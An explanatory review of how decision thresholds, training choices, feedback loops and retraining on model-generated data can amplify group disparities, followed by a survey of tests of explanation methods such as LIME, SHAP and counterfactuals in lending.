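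Plecko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call the amount of rounding for one person the *margin complement*. For a score $S$ and a threshold $t$, it is $M = \mathbb{1}(S \ge t) - S$, where the first term is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. Averaging over each group splits the approval gap into an inherited part and a part that the threshold adds:

$$\underbrace{P(\text{approve} \mid A) - P(\text{approve} \mid B)}_{1.0} = \underbrace{\bar{S}_A - \bar{S}_B}_{0.2} + \underbrace{\bar{M}_A - \bar{M}_B}_{0.8}$$

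In one example, an employer used to hire 51% of male applicants and 49% of female applicants. A system that applied a threshold of one half to these rates would hire every man and no woman.

Rounding can also remove a gap. At the two-thirds threshold from the earlier loan example, the lender would reject every applicant in both groups, so the approval gap would be zero.

The size of the distortion depends on how much information the model has about individuals. Suppose the lender also sees repayment records, and in both groups 90% of applicants with a clean record repay, compared with 10% of the others. Base rates of 60% in group A and 40% in group B then imply that 62.5% of group A and 37.5% of group B have clean records. The lender now approves only the applicants with clean records, so the gap in approval rates is 25 points instead of 100.

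*Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction* (Dong, Schein and colleagues, 2024) proves that when scores are calibrated and the system picks the more likely outcome for each person, the share of people assigned to an outcome can exceed the true share by at most the model's mean absolute error. This error is the average of one minus the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, so a perfect model would produce no shift. When the lender knows only an applicant's group, the error is 0.48 in each group, and the threshold moves each group's approval rate 40 points away from its base rate. With repayment records, the error is 0.18 and the shift is 2.5 points.

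Dong and colleagues found the effect in software that estimates voters' race from details such as name and location. Auditors use similar estimates when an organisation doesn't record race. In North Carolina, where most voters state their race when they register, a commercial voter file labelled 28.2% fewer people as African-American than had described themselves that way. Badly calibrated scores accounted for 16.3 points of the shortfall, and assigning each person their most likely label accounted for the other 11.9. Choosing the labels for the whole file together, so that the totals matched the scores, removed the 11.9 points and lowered accuracy only from 84.4% to 84.1%.

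This remedy would be harder for a lender to copy, because in the opening example it would have to approve 60% of group A and 40% of group B by choosing among applicants with identical scores. Plecko and Bareinboim suggest that regulators decide separately whether an input may pass on an existing difference and whether a threshold may enlarge it. They also divide both parts of the gap by cause, for example into a direct effect of sex and an indirect effect through education. Unlike the equation above, this finer division depends on a correct causal diagram.

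### Too much weight on weak inputs

A threshold can amplify a gap even when training has produced the best possible model, and training on limited data can add a separate distortion. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) measures how much more often a classifier predicts an outcome than the outcome occurs, which is a skew towards one outcome rather than a gap between groups.

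Part of the skew comes from maximizing accuracy. When the inputs are weak predictors and one outcome is common, the most accurate policy is to predict the common outcome for nearly everyone. Leino and colleagues give a formula for this skew when the inputs are normally distributed. If three quarters of people have the common outcome and the inputs separate the two classes by only half a standard deviation, the most accurate classifier predicts the common outcome for about 99% of people.

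The avoidable part comes from weak inputs, which are each only slightly predictive. Suppose half of all borrowers default. One strong input points towards default and another towards repayment, while a thousand weak inputs all point towards default. The right model would give each weak input a tiny weight. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce error, and with few records it tends to give the weak inputs too much weight. Each excess is small, but together they can make the model predict default for many borrowers who would repay. In a simulation with this structure, the classifier over-predicted the outcome favoured by the weak inputs by 24 points, although both outcomes were equally common. The effect shrinks as the training data grow, and some other training methods produce much less of it.

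Since this excess does not improve predictions, removing it can make a model less skewed and more accurate. Leino and colleagues kept only the most influential inputs. On one medical dataset, the skew fell from 47 points to 10, and accuracy rose from little better than chance to 90%. Their theory assumes that inputs are independent within each class, but the method also worked on image classifiers, where that assumption fails.

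For a lender, the skew becomes a disparity only if it affects one group more than another. That could happen if weak signs of default, such as a recent change of address, were more common in group B. The lender can test for this by comparing predicted with actual default rates in each group, because opposite errors could cancel out in an overall comparison.

### One shared model or two separate ones

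In *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) instead use separate models for each group as the baseline. They ask whether a single model trained on both groups produces a larger disparity, which they measure as a gap in prediction error, not in approvals.

Let $R_s(f)$ be the average squared error of model $f$ in group $s$. The calculation begins with a separate model for each group, $f_1$ and $f_2$. The gap between their errors is the *expected disparity*, which reflects how much harder one group is to predict. A single model $f$ trained on everyone then gives the *observed disparity*. Amplification is the ratio of the two:

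$$\text{amplification} = \frac{|R_2(f) - R_1(f)|}{|R_2(f_2) - R_1(f_1)|}$$

If the separate models have errors of 0.10 and 0.14, the expected disparity is 0.04. If the shared model has errors of 0.11 and 0.19, the observed disparity is 0.08, and the ratio of observed to expected disparity is 2. A ratio above 1 counts as amplification.

The ratio can exceed 1 even when both groups are the same size. For example, in a case with one input and no noise, the outcome might equal the input in group A and be three times the input in group B. The groups have equally many members, but the input has a variance of 4 in group A and 1 in group B. Separate models would predict both groups perfectly. A shared model has only one weight $w$, and minimising $4(w-1)^2 + (w-3)^2$ gives $w = 1.4$. Its error is 0.64 in group A and 2.56 in group B. Group A dominates the fit because its members have more extreme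 inputs, and recruiting more people from both groups would not change that. The ratio becomes infinite when separate models do equally well on both groups, as they do here, so the two disparities need reporting alongside it.

Subramonian and colleagues derive the ratio for *ridge regression*, which fits a linear formula and penalises large weights. To imitate models of different sizes, they first convert the inputs into a chosen number of random combinations, and the model learns one parameter for each. With two equally large groups, they find the following:

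- Very small models have a ratio close to 1.
- When there are more inputs than records, the ratio peaks where the number of parameters equals the number of records. At that point the model has just enough freedom to fit every record exactly, including the noise, and its errors are especially large. Bigger models still have a ratio above 1.
- With half as many parameters as records, the ratio can drop below 1. Each separate model has only half the records, so the separate models are now the ones that just fit their noise. The ratio falls because the baseline has got worse, not because the shared model has improved.

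Regularisation (a penalty on large weights) changes this pattern, as does stopping training early, which Subramonian and colleagues treat as equivalent to a stronger penalty. With three inputs for every four records, a strong penalty or short training keeps the ratio near 1. Weakening the penalty or training for longer raises the ratio in models with more parameters than records and lowers it in models with fewer. When the numbers of parameters and records are close, the ratio first falls and then rises, so an intermediate setting may be best. But a ratio near 1 may only mean that a heavily restricted model predicts both groups badly, so Subramonian and colleagues advise weighing the ratio against overall error.

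Training one model on both groups can also help the group with worse data. In one experiment, Subramonian and colleagues coloured images of handwritten digits red or green at random, then gave wrong labels to 5% of the red digits and 25% of the green ones. A neural network trained only on green digits did badly. A network trained on both colours learned from the cleaner red examples and performed similarly on both, so the observed disparity was much smaller than the expected disparity.

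The derivation assumes that inputs are normally distributed with no missing values, that the outcome depends linearly on them, and that the numbers of inputs and records grow large together. Lenders' models are rarely linear, so the theory is more useful for choosing which model sizes and penalties to test than for predicting a particular lender's disparity. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) agrees with the theory, reporting that amplification in image classifiers varied with model size and during training.

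### Patrols that follow their own records

Once a system is in use, its decisions can determine which facts are recorded. In an early test case from predictive policing, Kristian Lum and William Isaac (2016) simulated using PredPol, a commercial system that directs patrols to places with recent recorded crime, to police drug offences in Oakland, California. They compared the police records with a synthetic population of likely drug users based on public health surveys. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) recount in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* that the predictions moved far from the true crime rate and repeatedly sent police back to the same neighbourhoods.

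Ensign and colleagues explain this result with an urn model. One officer covers two areas, and the urn contains red balls for area A and black balls for area B. Each day the officer draws a ball, visits that area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour. Each crime found therefore makes the officer more likely to return to that area, while any crime in the other area goes unrecorded that day.

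If the two areas have the same crime rate, the share of red balls eventually settles at a random level, with probabilities that depend on the starting balls. With one ball of each colour at the start, every final split is equally likely, from almost no patrols in area A to almost all of them. The records therefore never show that the two areas have the same crime rate.

If the rates differ even slightly, the result is worse. If the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, and the urn is evenly split, B's share of new balls is 0.11 / (0.10 + 0.11), or 52.4%. Once B has 60% of the balls, its share of new ones is 62.3%. B's share of new balls is always larger than its current share of the urn, and Ensign and colleagues prove that B eventually gets all the patrols.

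Their correction discards some of the records. After finding a crime, the officer draws a second ball and records the crime only if the second ball is the other colour. If $p$ is A's share of the balls and $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ are the crime rates, the chance of adding a ball is

$$p\,\lambda_A(1-p) \ \text{ for A} \qquad \text{and} \qquad (1-p)\,\lambda_B\,p \ \text{ for B.}$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is the same in both, so new balls arrive in the ratio $\lambda_A : \lambda_B$ regardless of where the patrols have been. In the example, B's share settles at 52.4%. In practice, police who spend 90% of their time in one area would discard 90% of the incidents they discover there.

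Residents' crime reports do not depend on patrols, so including them weakens the feedback loop but does not remove it. Ensign and colleagues ran the urn model with estimated drug-crime rates for the two Oakland areas with the most recorded incidents. The area with the higher rate should have received 56.7% of patrols, but it received all of them when the model counted only crimes police discovered. When discovered and reported crimes count equally, their formula gives the area about 60%. The correction, which filters the input data, brought the share close to the true value in both the urn model and PredPol itself.

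These results assume that officers find crime at its true rate in the areas they visit, that residents everywhere report crime at its true rate, and that the system keeps only counts. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that reporting is noisy and uneven. If officers search more aggressively in one area, the corrected urn's estimates will reflect the intensity of searching as well as the crime rate. The same loop could arise in a benefits office that finds fraud only among the claimants it investigates, and the correction would work there only if investigations found fraud at its true rate.

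### Learning only from approved applicants

A lender faces a similar problem with selective labels, when it retrains its model only on the applicants it approved. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) uses an example with two kinds of applicant to show how badly this can go. The input is $x = -1$ for 90% of applicants and $x = 1$ for the other 10%, and everyone would repay. The model's score is $\theta x$, where $\theta$ ranges from 0 to a maximum $B$, and the lender approves applicants who score at least 0. A logistic curve converts the score into a predicted probability of repayment, so a score of 0 means 50%.

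If the lender could see everyone's outcomes, the best value of $\theta$ would be 0. Raising it would improve the prediction for the 10% but worsen it for the 90%. At $\theta = 0$ every score just meets the threshold, so the lender approves everyone.

Now suppose the lender starts with any positive $\theta$. It refuses the 90% and sees only the 10%, all of whom repay. A larger $\theta$ always fits these people better, so retraining pushes it to $B$, as far from the right value as the range allows. If $x$ marked group membership, two groups with identical repayment would end up with a 100-percentage-point gap in approval rates.

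The example proves that retraining on accepted cases can produce a model far from the right one. However, it depends on an unusually rigid model that cannot predict repayment for both kinds of applicant at once, so it does not indicate how large the error usually is.

### When people respond to predictions

Applicants in that example do not react to the model, but real applicants often do. *Performative prediction* is the study of models that change the data they are meant to predict. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) describe a bank that charges a higher interest rate because it predicts a high risk of default. The higher rate makes the loan harder to repay and can cause the default.

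In this theory, deploying a model with parameters $\theta$ produces a data distribution $D(\theta)$. A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the distribution it produces, so that retraining leaves it unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues, who introduced the framework in 2020, proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if

$$\frac{\epsilon\beta}{\gamma} < 1.$$

Here $\epsilon$ measures how strongly the data shift when the model changes, $\beta$ measures how strongly a shift in the data changes the slope of the training loss, and $\gamma$ measures how sharply the loss curves upward away from its minimum. If the ratio is 0.5, each round of retraining at least halves the distance to the stable model. A stable model may be unfair, and a better one may be available. The bank's model could be stable because high interest rates cause the defaults it predicted.

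The theorem also assumes that the lender sees everyone's outcomes, and Valdrighi and colleagues offer a remedy for when it doesn't. The lender uses real outcomes for approved applicants. For each refused applicant, it sets a lower and an upper bound on the chance of repayment, $l$ and $u$, and trains against an approximation of the worst case between them. For a logistic model, one round of this robust retraining differs from retraining on full information by at most

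$$\frac{R}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(1-O)(u-l)\right],$$

where $R$ is the largest possible size of an applicant's inputs and $O$ is 1 for approved applicants and 0 for refused ones. If the lender refuses 40% of applicants and the bounds are 30 points apart, the expectation is 0.12. Narrowing the bounds to 10 points reduces it to 0.04.

Applied to the two kinds of applicant, their formula improves the parameter estimate, but a small remaining error can still cause a very large error in the decisions. If the lender knows nothing about the refused 90%, the bounds are 0 and 1, and robust retraining sets $\theta$ to about 0.1 instead of $B$. That is close to the right value of 0, but the 90% still score slightly below the threshold, so the lender still refuses them. If the lender could establish that at least half of them would repay, the formula would give exactly 0 and everyone would get a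 loan.

Valdrighi and colleagues tighten such bounds with records of people whom earlier models accepted, assuming that the chance of repayment changes only gradually. They prove that robust retraining stays within a bounded distance of the stable model, but do not prove that it converges. In a simulated lending market, robust retraining performed almost as well as retraining with every outcome visible.

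Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more optimistic about strong feedback. Suppose the average outcome for a person is $s + \beta f$, where $s$ is a *stable signal* that does not depend on the model, $f$ is the current prediction and $\beta$ is now the strength of feedback. If training includes a penalty $\delta$ on large predictions, each round replaces $f$ with

$$f_{\text{new}} = \frac{s + \beta f}{1 + \delta}.$$

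Predictions converge to $s/(1+\delta-\beta)$ whenever $\beta$ lies between $-(1+\delta)$ and $1+\delta$. With $s = 0.2$ and $\beta = 1.5$, they grow without limit if there is no penalty, but settle at 0.4 if $\delta = 1$. When everyone experiences the same feedback, each person's final prediction is the same multiple of their stable signal, so the predictions rank people correctly.

The formula also implies that retraining can converge and still create a disparity when feedback differs between groups. For example, an employer might give better projects to staff with higher predicted performance, and its managers might follow the predictions more closely for group A. Suppose two employees have the same stable signal of 0.2, but $\beta$ is 1.5 in group A and 1.0 in group B. With $\delta = 1$, their predictions settle at 0.4 and 0.2, although they are equally able. Even with equal feedback,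 any disparity already in the stable signal would remain. Hardt's model also assumes that outcomes are available across the whole range of people, which selective labels rule out.

### Loops that widen gaps and loops that narrow them

Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, reviewed 24 papers and sorted the feedback loops in them by which part of the system a decision changes.

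| Type of loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | who applies | a group with low admission rates stops applying to a college |
| Individual | a person's actual characteristics | recommended news articles shift a reader's opinions |
| Feature | a person's recorded inputs | a repaid loan raises a credit score and a default lowers it |
| Outcome | the outcome being predicted | a higher interest rate makes default more likely |
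| Model | the data for retraining | a lender learns about repayment only from people it approved |

Several feedback loops can run at once. A bank that charges risky applicants more changes their outcomes. If it refuses other applicants, it also limits its own training data. People may also deliberately change their inputs or characteristics, which Pagan and colleagues call an adversarial loop.

They conclude that feedback can perpetuate, reinforce or reduce bias, and the credit-score loop can do any of these. Suppose a repaid loan adds 10 points to a borrower's score and a default removes 20. If 80% of the borrowers in a low-scoring group repay, their scores rise by 4 points on average, which narrows the gap with a higher-scoring group whose scores stay the same. If only 60% repay, their scores fall by 2 points and the gap widens. An approval policy that seems generous can therefore leave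 a group worse off, though a cautious policy can also harm the group by denying its members the chance to improve their records.

Some feedback loops make a prediction less likely to come true. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of a hospital that offers follow-up care to patients with a high predicted risk of readmission. If the care works, fewer of them return. When those patients come mainly from one group, the loop narrows the gap in readmissions between groups. However, the new records then show patients with the same symptoms doing well, so a later model that doesn't account for the follow-up care may rate such patients as low risk. The hospital may then stop offering them that care.

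### Models trained on the output of models

Feedback can also occur when models train on labels or text that a model produced. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, imagine a set of photographs of female healthcare workers in which nurses outnumber doctors two to one and nothing in the pictures distinguishes them. The most accurate classifier labels every new photograph "nurse". If the original set has 600 nurses and 300 doctors and users add 900 photographs with the model's labels, the share of nurses rises from 67% to 83%. The classifier rounds its answers as in the threshold problem, but here those answers become training data. A model that randomly labeled two thirds of the new photographs "nurse" and the rest "doctor" would get more of them wrong but would keep the share at 67%.

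Taori and Hashimoto turn this into a limit on long-run amplification. In each round, people add $m$ labelled examples and the model adds $k$. If training never moves the bias of the model's output more than $\delta$ away from the bias of its training data, the total amplification stays below

$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

however many rounds there are. With $\delta$ at 2 points and equal numbers of human and model labels, the limit is 4 points. With nine model labels for every human one, it is 20 points, and with no new human labels the formula gives no limit at all. The proof assumes that the mix of photographs never changes and that the new human labels are as good as the original ones.

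Their experiments mostly fit this account. Feedback was stable in a simple image-classification task. Gender bias grew in a task that involved identifying who was doing what in a picture. Toxicity and repetition grew in a language model, though much less when it sampled its text than when it searched for the most likely wording. Overfitting the language model to its training data also made feedback more stable, because its output then resembled that data more closely.

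A lender could create such a loop by filling in the missing outcomes of refused applicants with its own model's predictions. If it rounded those predictions to "repay" or "default", it would have the same problem as the nurse classifier. Keeping them as probabilities would avoid that problem, but any errors in the probabilities would remain. To get the equivalent of fresh human labels, the lender would have to approve some applicants whom the model would refuse and see whether they repaid.

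Later researchers studied generated data more broadly. In a 2024 paper cited in *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026), Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot concluded that training on synthetic data amplifies bias, and called the problem a fairness feedback loop. Hardt cites several studies in which fresh or accumulated real data stabilised the loop, and his own analysis of language models is consistent with their results.

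*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) used a dataset of short biographies to test language models that continued training on generated text. Gaps between demographic groups widened well before the usual signs of declining quality appeared. They widened most when models trained repeatedly on their own output. In some cases the gaps grew while perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, was still improving, so a developer who monitored only perplexity would have thought the model was getting better.

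## Experiments that test explanation methods against known answers

The proofs about explanations cover guarantees and worst cases, not how well LIME and SHAP do on more typical models. To test that, researchers build a model whose dependence on its inputs they already know, run the explanation method (the *explainer*) on it, and measure the error. They can't do this with a lender's own model because nobody knows what the correct explanation would be.

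Suppose the model computes a score of $3a + bc$ and ignores a fourth input, $d$. For an applicant with $a = 1$, $b = 2$ and $c = 2$, the score is 7, of which 3 comes from $a$ and 4 from $b$ and $c$ together. An explainer that uses only inputs and outputs might give 2.5 to $a$, 1 to $b$, 2.5 to $c$ and 1 to $d$. These values also add up to 7, so checking the total would not reveal that the explainer has wrongly credited $d$.

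### Choosing the answer key

The known answer can describe either the process that generated the data or the model trained on them. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, argue for judging an explainer against the model, even if the model relies on a spurious pattern. One dataset in *AGOP-IxG* (2026) instead takes the correct scores from the formula that generated the data, in which 15 of the 20 inputs are pure noise. If the trained model had picked up some of that noise, an explainer that correctly reported this would score lower.

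*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) avoids the problem by running every test twice. The first run uses the formula that generated the data as the model, so any error must come from the explainer. The second uses a fitted model, where the explainer's errors mix with the model's own. *XAI-Units* (2025) instead specifies the model by hand, much as programmers write small tests for each part of a program.

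Miró-Nicolau and colleagues establish the correct answers by changing the input and measuring the effect. They build on an earlier set of artificial bird pictures, in which a tester can remove a wing cleanly and record how far the model's score falls. They treat that fall as the wing's true importance. They extended the method to black-and-white images, tables and time series, tested nine widely used explainers, and found "significant limitations". However, removing one part at a time is only one way to define importance. If a lender refuses anyone with a recent default or a court judgment, and an applicant has both, removing either one does not change the decision. Each would have a true importance of zero under this definition, although together they fully account for the refusal.

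### Where LIME and SHAP begin to fail

Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) ran the largest of these tests in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*. They generated 2,000 random formulas, each a sum of separate terms, and varied the numbers of inputs, unused inputs and *interactions* (terms such as $bc$ that depend on several inputs jointly). For each interaction, they added up the explainer's scores for its inputs before comparing the total with the known answer. In the opening example, they would compare 2.5 with 3 for $a$, and 3.5 with 4 for $b$ and $c$ together.

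One of their error measures is *cosine distance*, which compares the proportions of two sets of scores. It is 0 when the proportions match, 1 when they are unrelated and 2 when they are exactly opposite. The opening example has an error of about 0.03.

Every explainer became less accurate as the formulas gained inputs or interactions, or as each interaction combined more inputs. SHAP remained the most accurate. LIME returned no usable result for a substantial share of the formulas. Its average error seemed to fall as inputs were added because it succeeded only on the simpler formulas.

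Carmichael and Scheirer then trained models on real data, restricting them to sums of terms so that the true contributions were still known. The table shows some of the cosine distances. A partial dependence plot (PDP) gives the average effect of an input on the output, and MAPLE is another method that fits a simple model near the case being explained.

| Data | Model | PDP | LIME | MAPLE | SHAP |
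|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity credit | sum of smooth curves | 0.795 | 0.949 | 0.962 | 0.003 |
| Home equity credit | neural network | 0.761 | 0.193 | 0.270 | 0.001 |
| Reoffending | sum of smooth curves | 0.821 | 0.781 | 0.863 | 0.000 |
| Reoffending | neural network | 0.328 | 0.062 | 0.274 | 0.001 |
| Handwritten digits | neural network | 0.660 | 0.253 | 0.318 | 0.049 |

On one of the credit models, LIME's scores were almost unrelated to the true contributions. SHAP's were nearly perfect, but the design of the test favours it. If a model is a sum of terms, the exact population version of SHAP divides each term only among the inputs in that term, so adding those scores back together always recovers the right total. SHAP's errors should therefore come mainly from estimation, because the number of input combinations doubles with each new input and the software has to sample them.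 The test also can't show whether SHAP divides an interaction sensibly between its inputs, which is what its critics dispute. The result is compatible with the finding of Bilodeau and colleagues that SHAP performed close to guessing, because they tested whether it could tell if raising an input would raise the output.

SHAPR, a variant of SHAP that allows for correlation between inputs, did worse than ordinary SHAP. Carmichael and Scheirer found this surprising, but part of the reason may be that such a method shares credit among correlated inputs, which is an error under this answer key. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends reporting the population version by default for tabular data, and discussing the other version when the correlation is structural, such as when one column is calculated from another.

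Carmichael and Scheirer also checked whether explainers whose scores added up to the model's output were the most faithful. The rank correlation ranged from 0.2 to 1, so scores that add up correctly are weak evidence of a good explanation. They expect ordinary neural networks to be even harder to explain, because these usually contain more interactions than the models in the test.

### Comparing a trained model with a random one

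An explainer should at least give different results for a model that has learned something and one that hasn't. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, using image classifiers and explainers that produce a heat map of the important pixels. They replaced the network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back towards the input, and compared the new heat maps with the original. They also trained networks on shuffled labels. Some methods passed, including the plain gradient. Maps from guided backpropagation, a popular refinement of the gradient, barely changed when the upper layers were random, and they resembled the output of a simple edge detector.

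Later researchers questioned how much this check proves. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that some of the failures came from the choice of image tasks rather than the explainers. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) found that uninformative heat maps can score well on the check. They also found that strong signals from the lower layers tend to survive when the layers above them are random, so even a good heat map should change only partly. Passing shows very little, because an explainer that returned random numbers would also pass. A failure is more informative, but it needs checking on a second task.

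Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) report a related result for tabular data in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. They trained a classifier to diagnose breast cancer with 96% accuracy and trained the same classifier on random labels. The SHAP scores of the two were hard to tell apart, so a reader who saw only the scores could not have judged whether the model had learned anything.

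### Deleting, inserting, perturbing and retraining

A lender's real model comes with no known correct explanations to compare against, so testers change the inputs and observe how the output changes. There are four main ways to do this.

In a *deletion test*, the tester ranks an applicant's inputs by their scores in the explanation. Starting with the top one, the tester replaces each input in turn with a neutral value, such as the average, and reruns the model after each replacement. If the explanation is faithful, the model's score for its original decision should fall quickly. *TabSHAP* (2026) uses the curve of these model scores to check explanations of a language model that reads each record as text, so the tester can leave a field out instead of replacing it.

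The main flaw of deletion is that it creates people unlike any real applicant. Replacing a 20-year-old's time in their current job with an average of 11 years creates an applicant who started work at nine. The training data contained no such case, so the model's score may change because the case is strange rather than because the input was important. Deletion can also miss an important input if another input carries the same information.

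An *insertion test* works in the opposite direction. The tester starts with neutral values everywhere and restores the applicant's real values, highest-ranked first. If the ranking is accurate, the score should recover quickly. The cases are least realistic at the start, when only one value is real and the rest are averages, and these early steps strongly affect the result.

A *perturbation test* stays closer to real cases. The tester makes small random changes to the inputs that the explanation ranks highest, then does the same to the remaining inputs. If the explanation is right, the output should change in the first case but not in the second. However, small changes only test the system's behaviour near the original inputs. If a decision tree changes its output at an income of £32,000, random changes of £500 won't affect the result for someone earning £30,000, so income will seem irrelevant.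 The common versions also measure only the size of the change in output, so they don't check whether the explanation gives the right direction for each input's effect.

Retraining is another way to keep unfamiliar inputs from distorting a test. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker and colleagues (2019) removed the pixels an explanation method ranked highest from every image, trained a new network on the altered images, and measured the loss of accuracy. Many popular methods did no better than a random ranking. Because the new network had trained on incomplete images, their unfamiliarity could not explain the result.

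However, retraining produces a different model from the one that made the decisions. Suppose a lender's data contain income twice, once from the application form and once from bank records, and the model uses only the form. A correct explanation ranks the form's income column first. When the tester removes that column and retrains, the new model uses the bank records and is just as accurate, so the correct explanation appears to be wrong. Retraining also tests rankings over a whole dataset, so it can't check the explanation in one applicant's letter.

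### When the tests disagree

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cite a review that counted more than 400 measures of explanation quality. They also cite several studies that found many common measures unreliable. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) examined why measures of faithfulness conflict. They rewrote eight published criteria in a common form and constructed a small example in which a different explanation is best under each of three criteria.

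The example is a loan application with four adverse entries and a refusal score of 20. Neutralising each entry alone would lower the score by 12 for entry 1, 3 for entry 2, 2 for entry 3 and 1 for entry 4. The table compares three explanations of the refusal.

| | Explanation A | Explanation B | Explanation C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for entries 1 to 4 | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2, 1, 4, 3 |
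| Two highest entries | 1 and 2 | 2 and 3 | 3 and 4 |
| Mean squared error in predicting single changes (lower is better) | **0** | 25.5 | 28 |
| Fall in score if only the two highest remain (lower is better) | 19 | **13** | 14 |
| Fall in score if the two highest are neutralised (higher is better) | 14 | 15 | **19** |

Explanation A predicts the effect of each single change perfectly. But when only its two highest entries remain, the score drops to 1, so they support very little of the refusal by themselves. Neutralising entry 3 or entry 4 alone has a small effect, but neutralising both removes almost the whole score. The criteria can therefore conflict even for a model in which no adverse entry ever lowers the score, though this example does not estimate how often they conflict in practice.

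Shanklin and colleagues argue that no criterion is correct in general, because a list of scores can be interpreted in different ways. It could mean that the named inputs were enough for the decision, that the decision would have changed without them, or that the scores predict the effect of each change to the inputs. The tester has to decide which meaning matters to the recipient.

Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for choosing the reasons in refusal letters. It uses a version of SHAP that compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. In an invented case, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit raise the predicted risk by 4 points, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The procedure splits the joint effect into 2 points each, so a letter limited to two reasons would name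 missed payments and enquiries. If the record of credit use was wrong, correcting it would lower the predicted risk by 4 points, more than correcting either of the named entries, but the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

It therefore makes sense for an applicant looking for errors to test the effect of correcting each entry. This test is also incomplete, because it gives no weight to either of two entries when each alone would be enough for a refusal. Shanklin and colleagues also favour a reference profile close to the approval threshold. The Wells Fargo illustration used a much stronger profile, with each input at the 75th percentile, which shows applicants how they differ from an excellent candidate rather than what they lacked for approval.

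### Different explainers, different reasons

Explanation methods also give conflicting results. Bordt and colleagues applied four of them to one prediction from a model trained on US census data. SHAP gave a large score to the first of the 12 inputs, while a method based on counterfactuals ranked the ninth input highest. For predictions about other people, the explanations partly matched.

The rate of disagreement between explanations depends on the data and on what counts as agreement. Two explanations may share the same main reason but differ on everything else. Létoffé and colleagues found that even two Shapley-based rankings ranged from no overlap on one dataset to strong similarity on another.

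Counterfactuals are even less consistent. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person in a standard German credit dataset when they used a common type of model. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for a second model that had made the same decision.

Krishna and colleagues found that explainers often disagree and that practitioners have no principled way to choose between them; the data scientists in their study often relied on ad hoc rules of thumb (cited in Carmichael and Scheirer, 2021, *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*). In their later paper, Carmichael and Scheirer warn that users can adjust an explainer's settings until the results "look right". This favours explanations that match the user's existing beliefs and could hide the kind of mistake that LIME exposed in the newsgroup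 classifier.

Some disagreement between explanations is harmless. A SHAP score and a counterfactual measure different things, so both can be correct. Bordt and colleagues accept this but point out that someone still has to decide which explanation the applicant sees.

### When the lender chooses the explanation

Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings, such as when a developer looks for faults in a model, from adversarial ones, such as when a refused applicant may challenge the lender. The lender knows that the applicant could use the explanation as evidence, so it has a reason to prefer explanations that are hard to contest. It also has many to choose from, because it selects the model, the explainer, the settings and the reference data, and there is no agreed standard for which combination is correct.

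They add that checking an explanation requires the ability to run the model. An examiner who can run the model could test its decisions directly, for example by comparing approval rates between groups on data the examiner chooses, and would not need the lender's explanations.

The argument shows that lenders have an incentive and an opportunity, but not how often they act on them. It is also stronger for examiners than for applicants, who usually can't run the model and may have no other evidence. The choice of explainer is also limited, because tests with known answers can rule out some explainers for some models. Still, *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision (2023)* found that even a deliberately discriminatory system could give most people a justification that holds up when checked, if they couldn't compare their cases.

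Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, tested whether an auditor could detect cherry-picked explanations. They call an explanation cherry-picked if a better one was available under the provider's own rule for ranking them. In their example, a lender tells a woman that she would have got the loan with a higher income and two more years of work, but withholds the simpler counterfactual that she would have got it if she had been a man. Their experiments used census data and DiCE, a program that searches for counterfactuals partly at random. The simulated provider avoided any counterfactual that changed sex, relationship or marital status.

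An auditor with full access has the code, the model, the stated ranking rule and the random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices), and can rerun the search to look for better counterfactuals. This worked when the stated rule was to prefer the closest counterfactual, because the reported ones were on average further away than necessary. It worked poorly when the rule was to change the fewest inputs, because many counterfactuals tied. None of the first 10 cases showed a discrepancy, and only 8 of the first 100 did. Even if the results matched exactly, the auditor could not tell whether the provider had tried other settings and left them out of its report.

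Partial access makes the task harder because, if the auditor doesn't know the seeds, a difference in quality could be due to chance. Hinns and colleagues ran the search with 50 seeds for the model and 50 for the counterfactuals, with and without the restriction on sensitive inputs, and averaged each run over 500 people. In 25 of the 100 matched pairs, the restricted search changed fewer inputs on average. An auditor who assumed that selective explanations must be lower quality would have missed these cases. Switching to another search method within DiCE made more difference than changing the seed.

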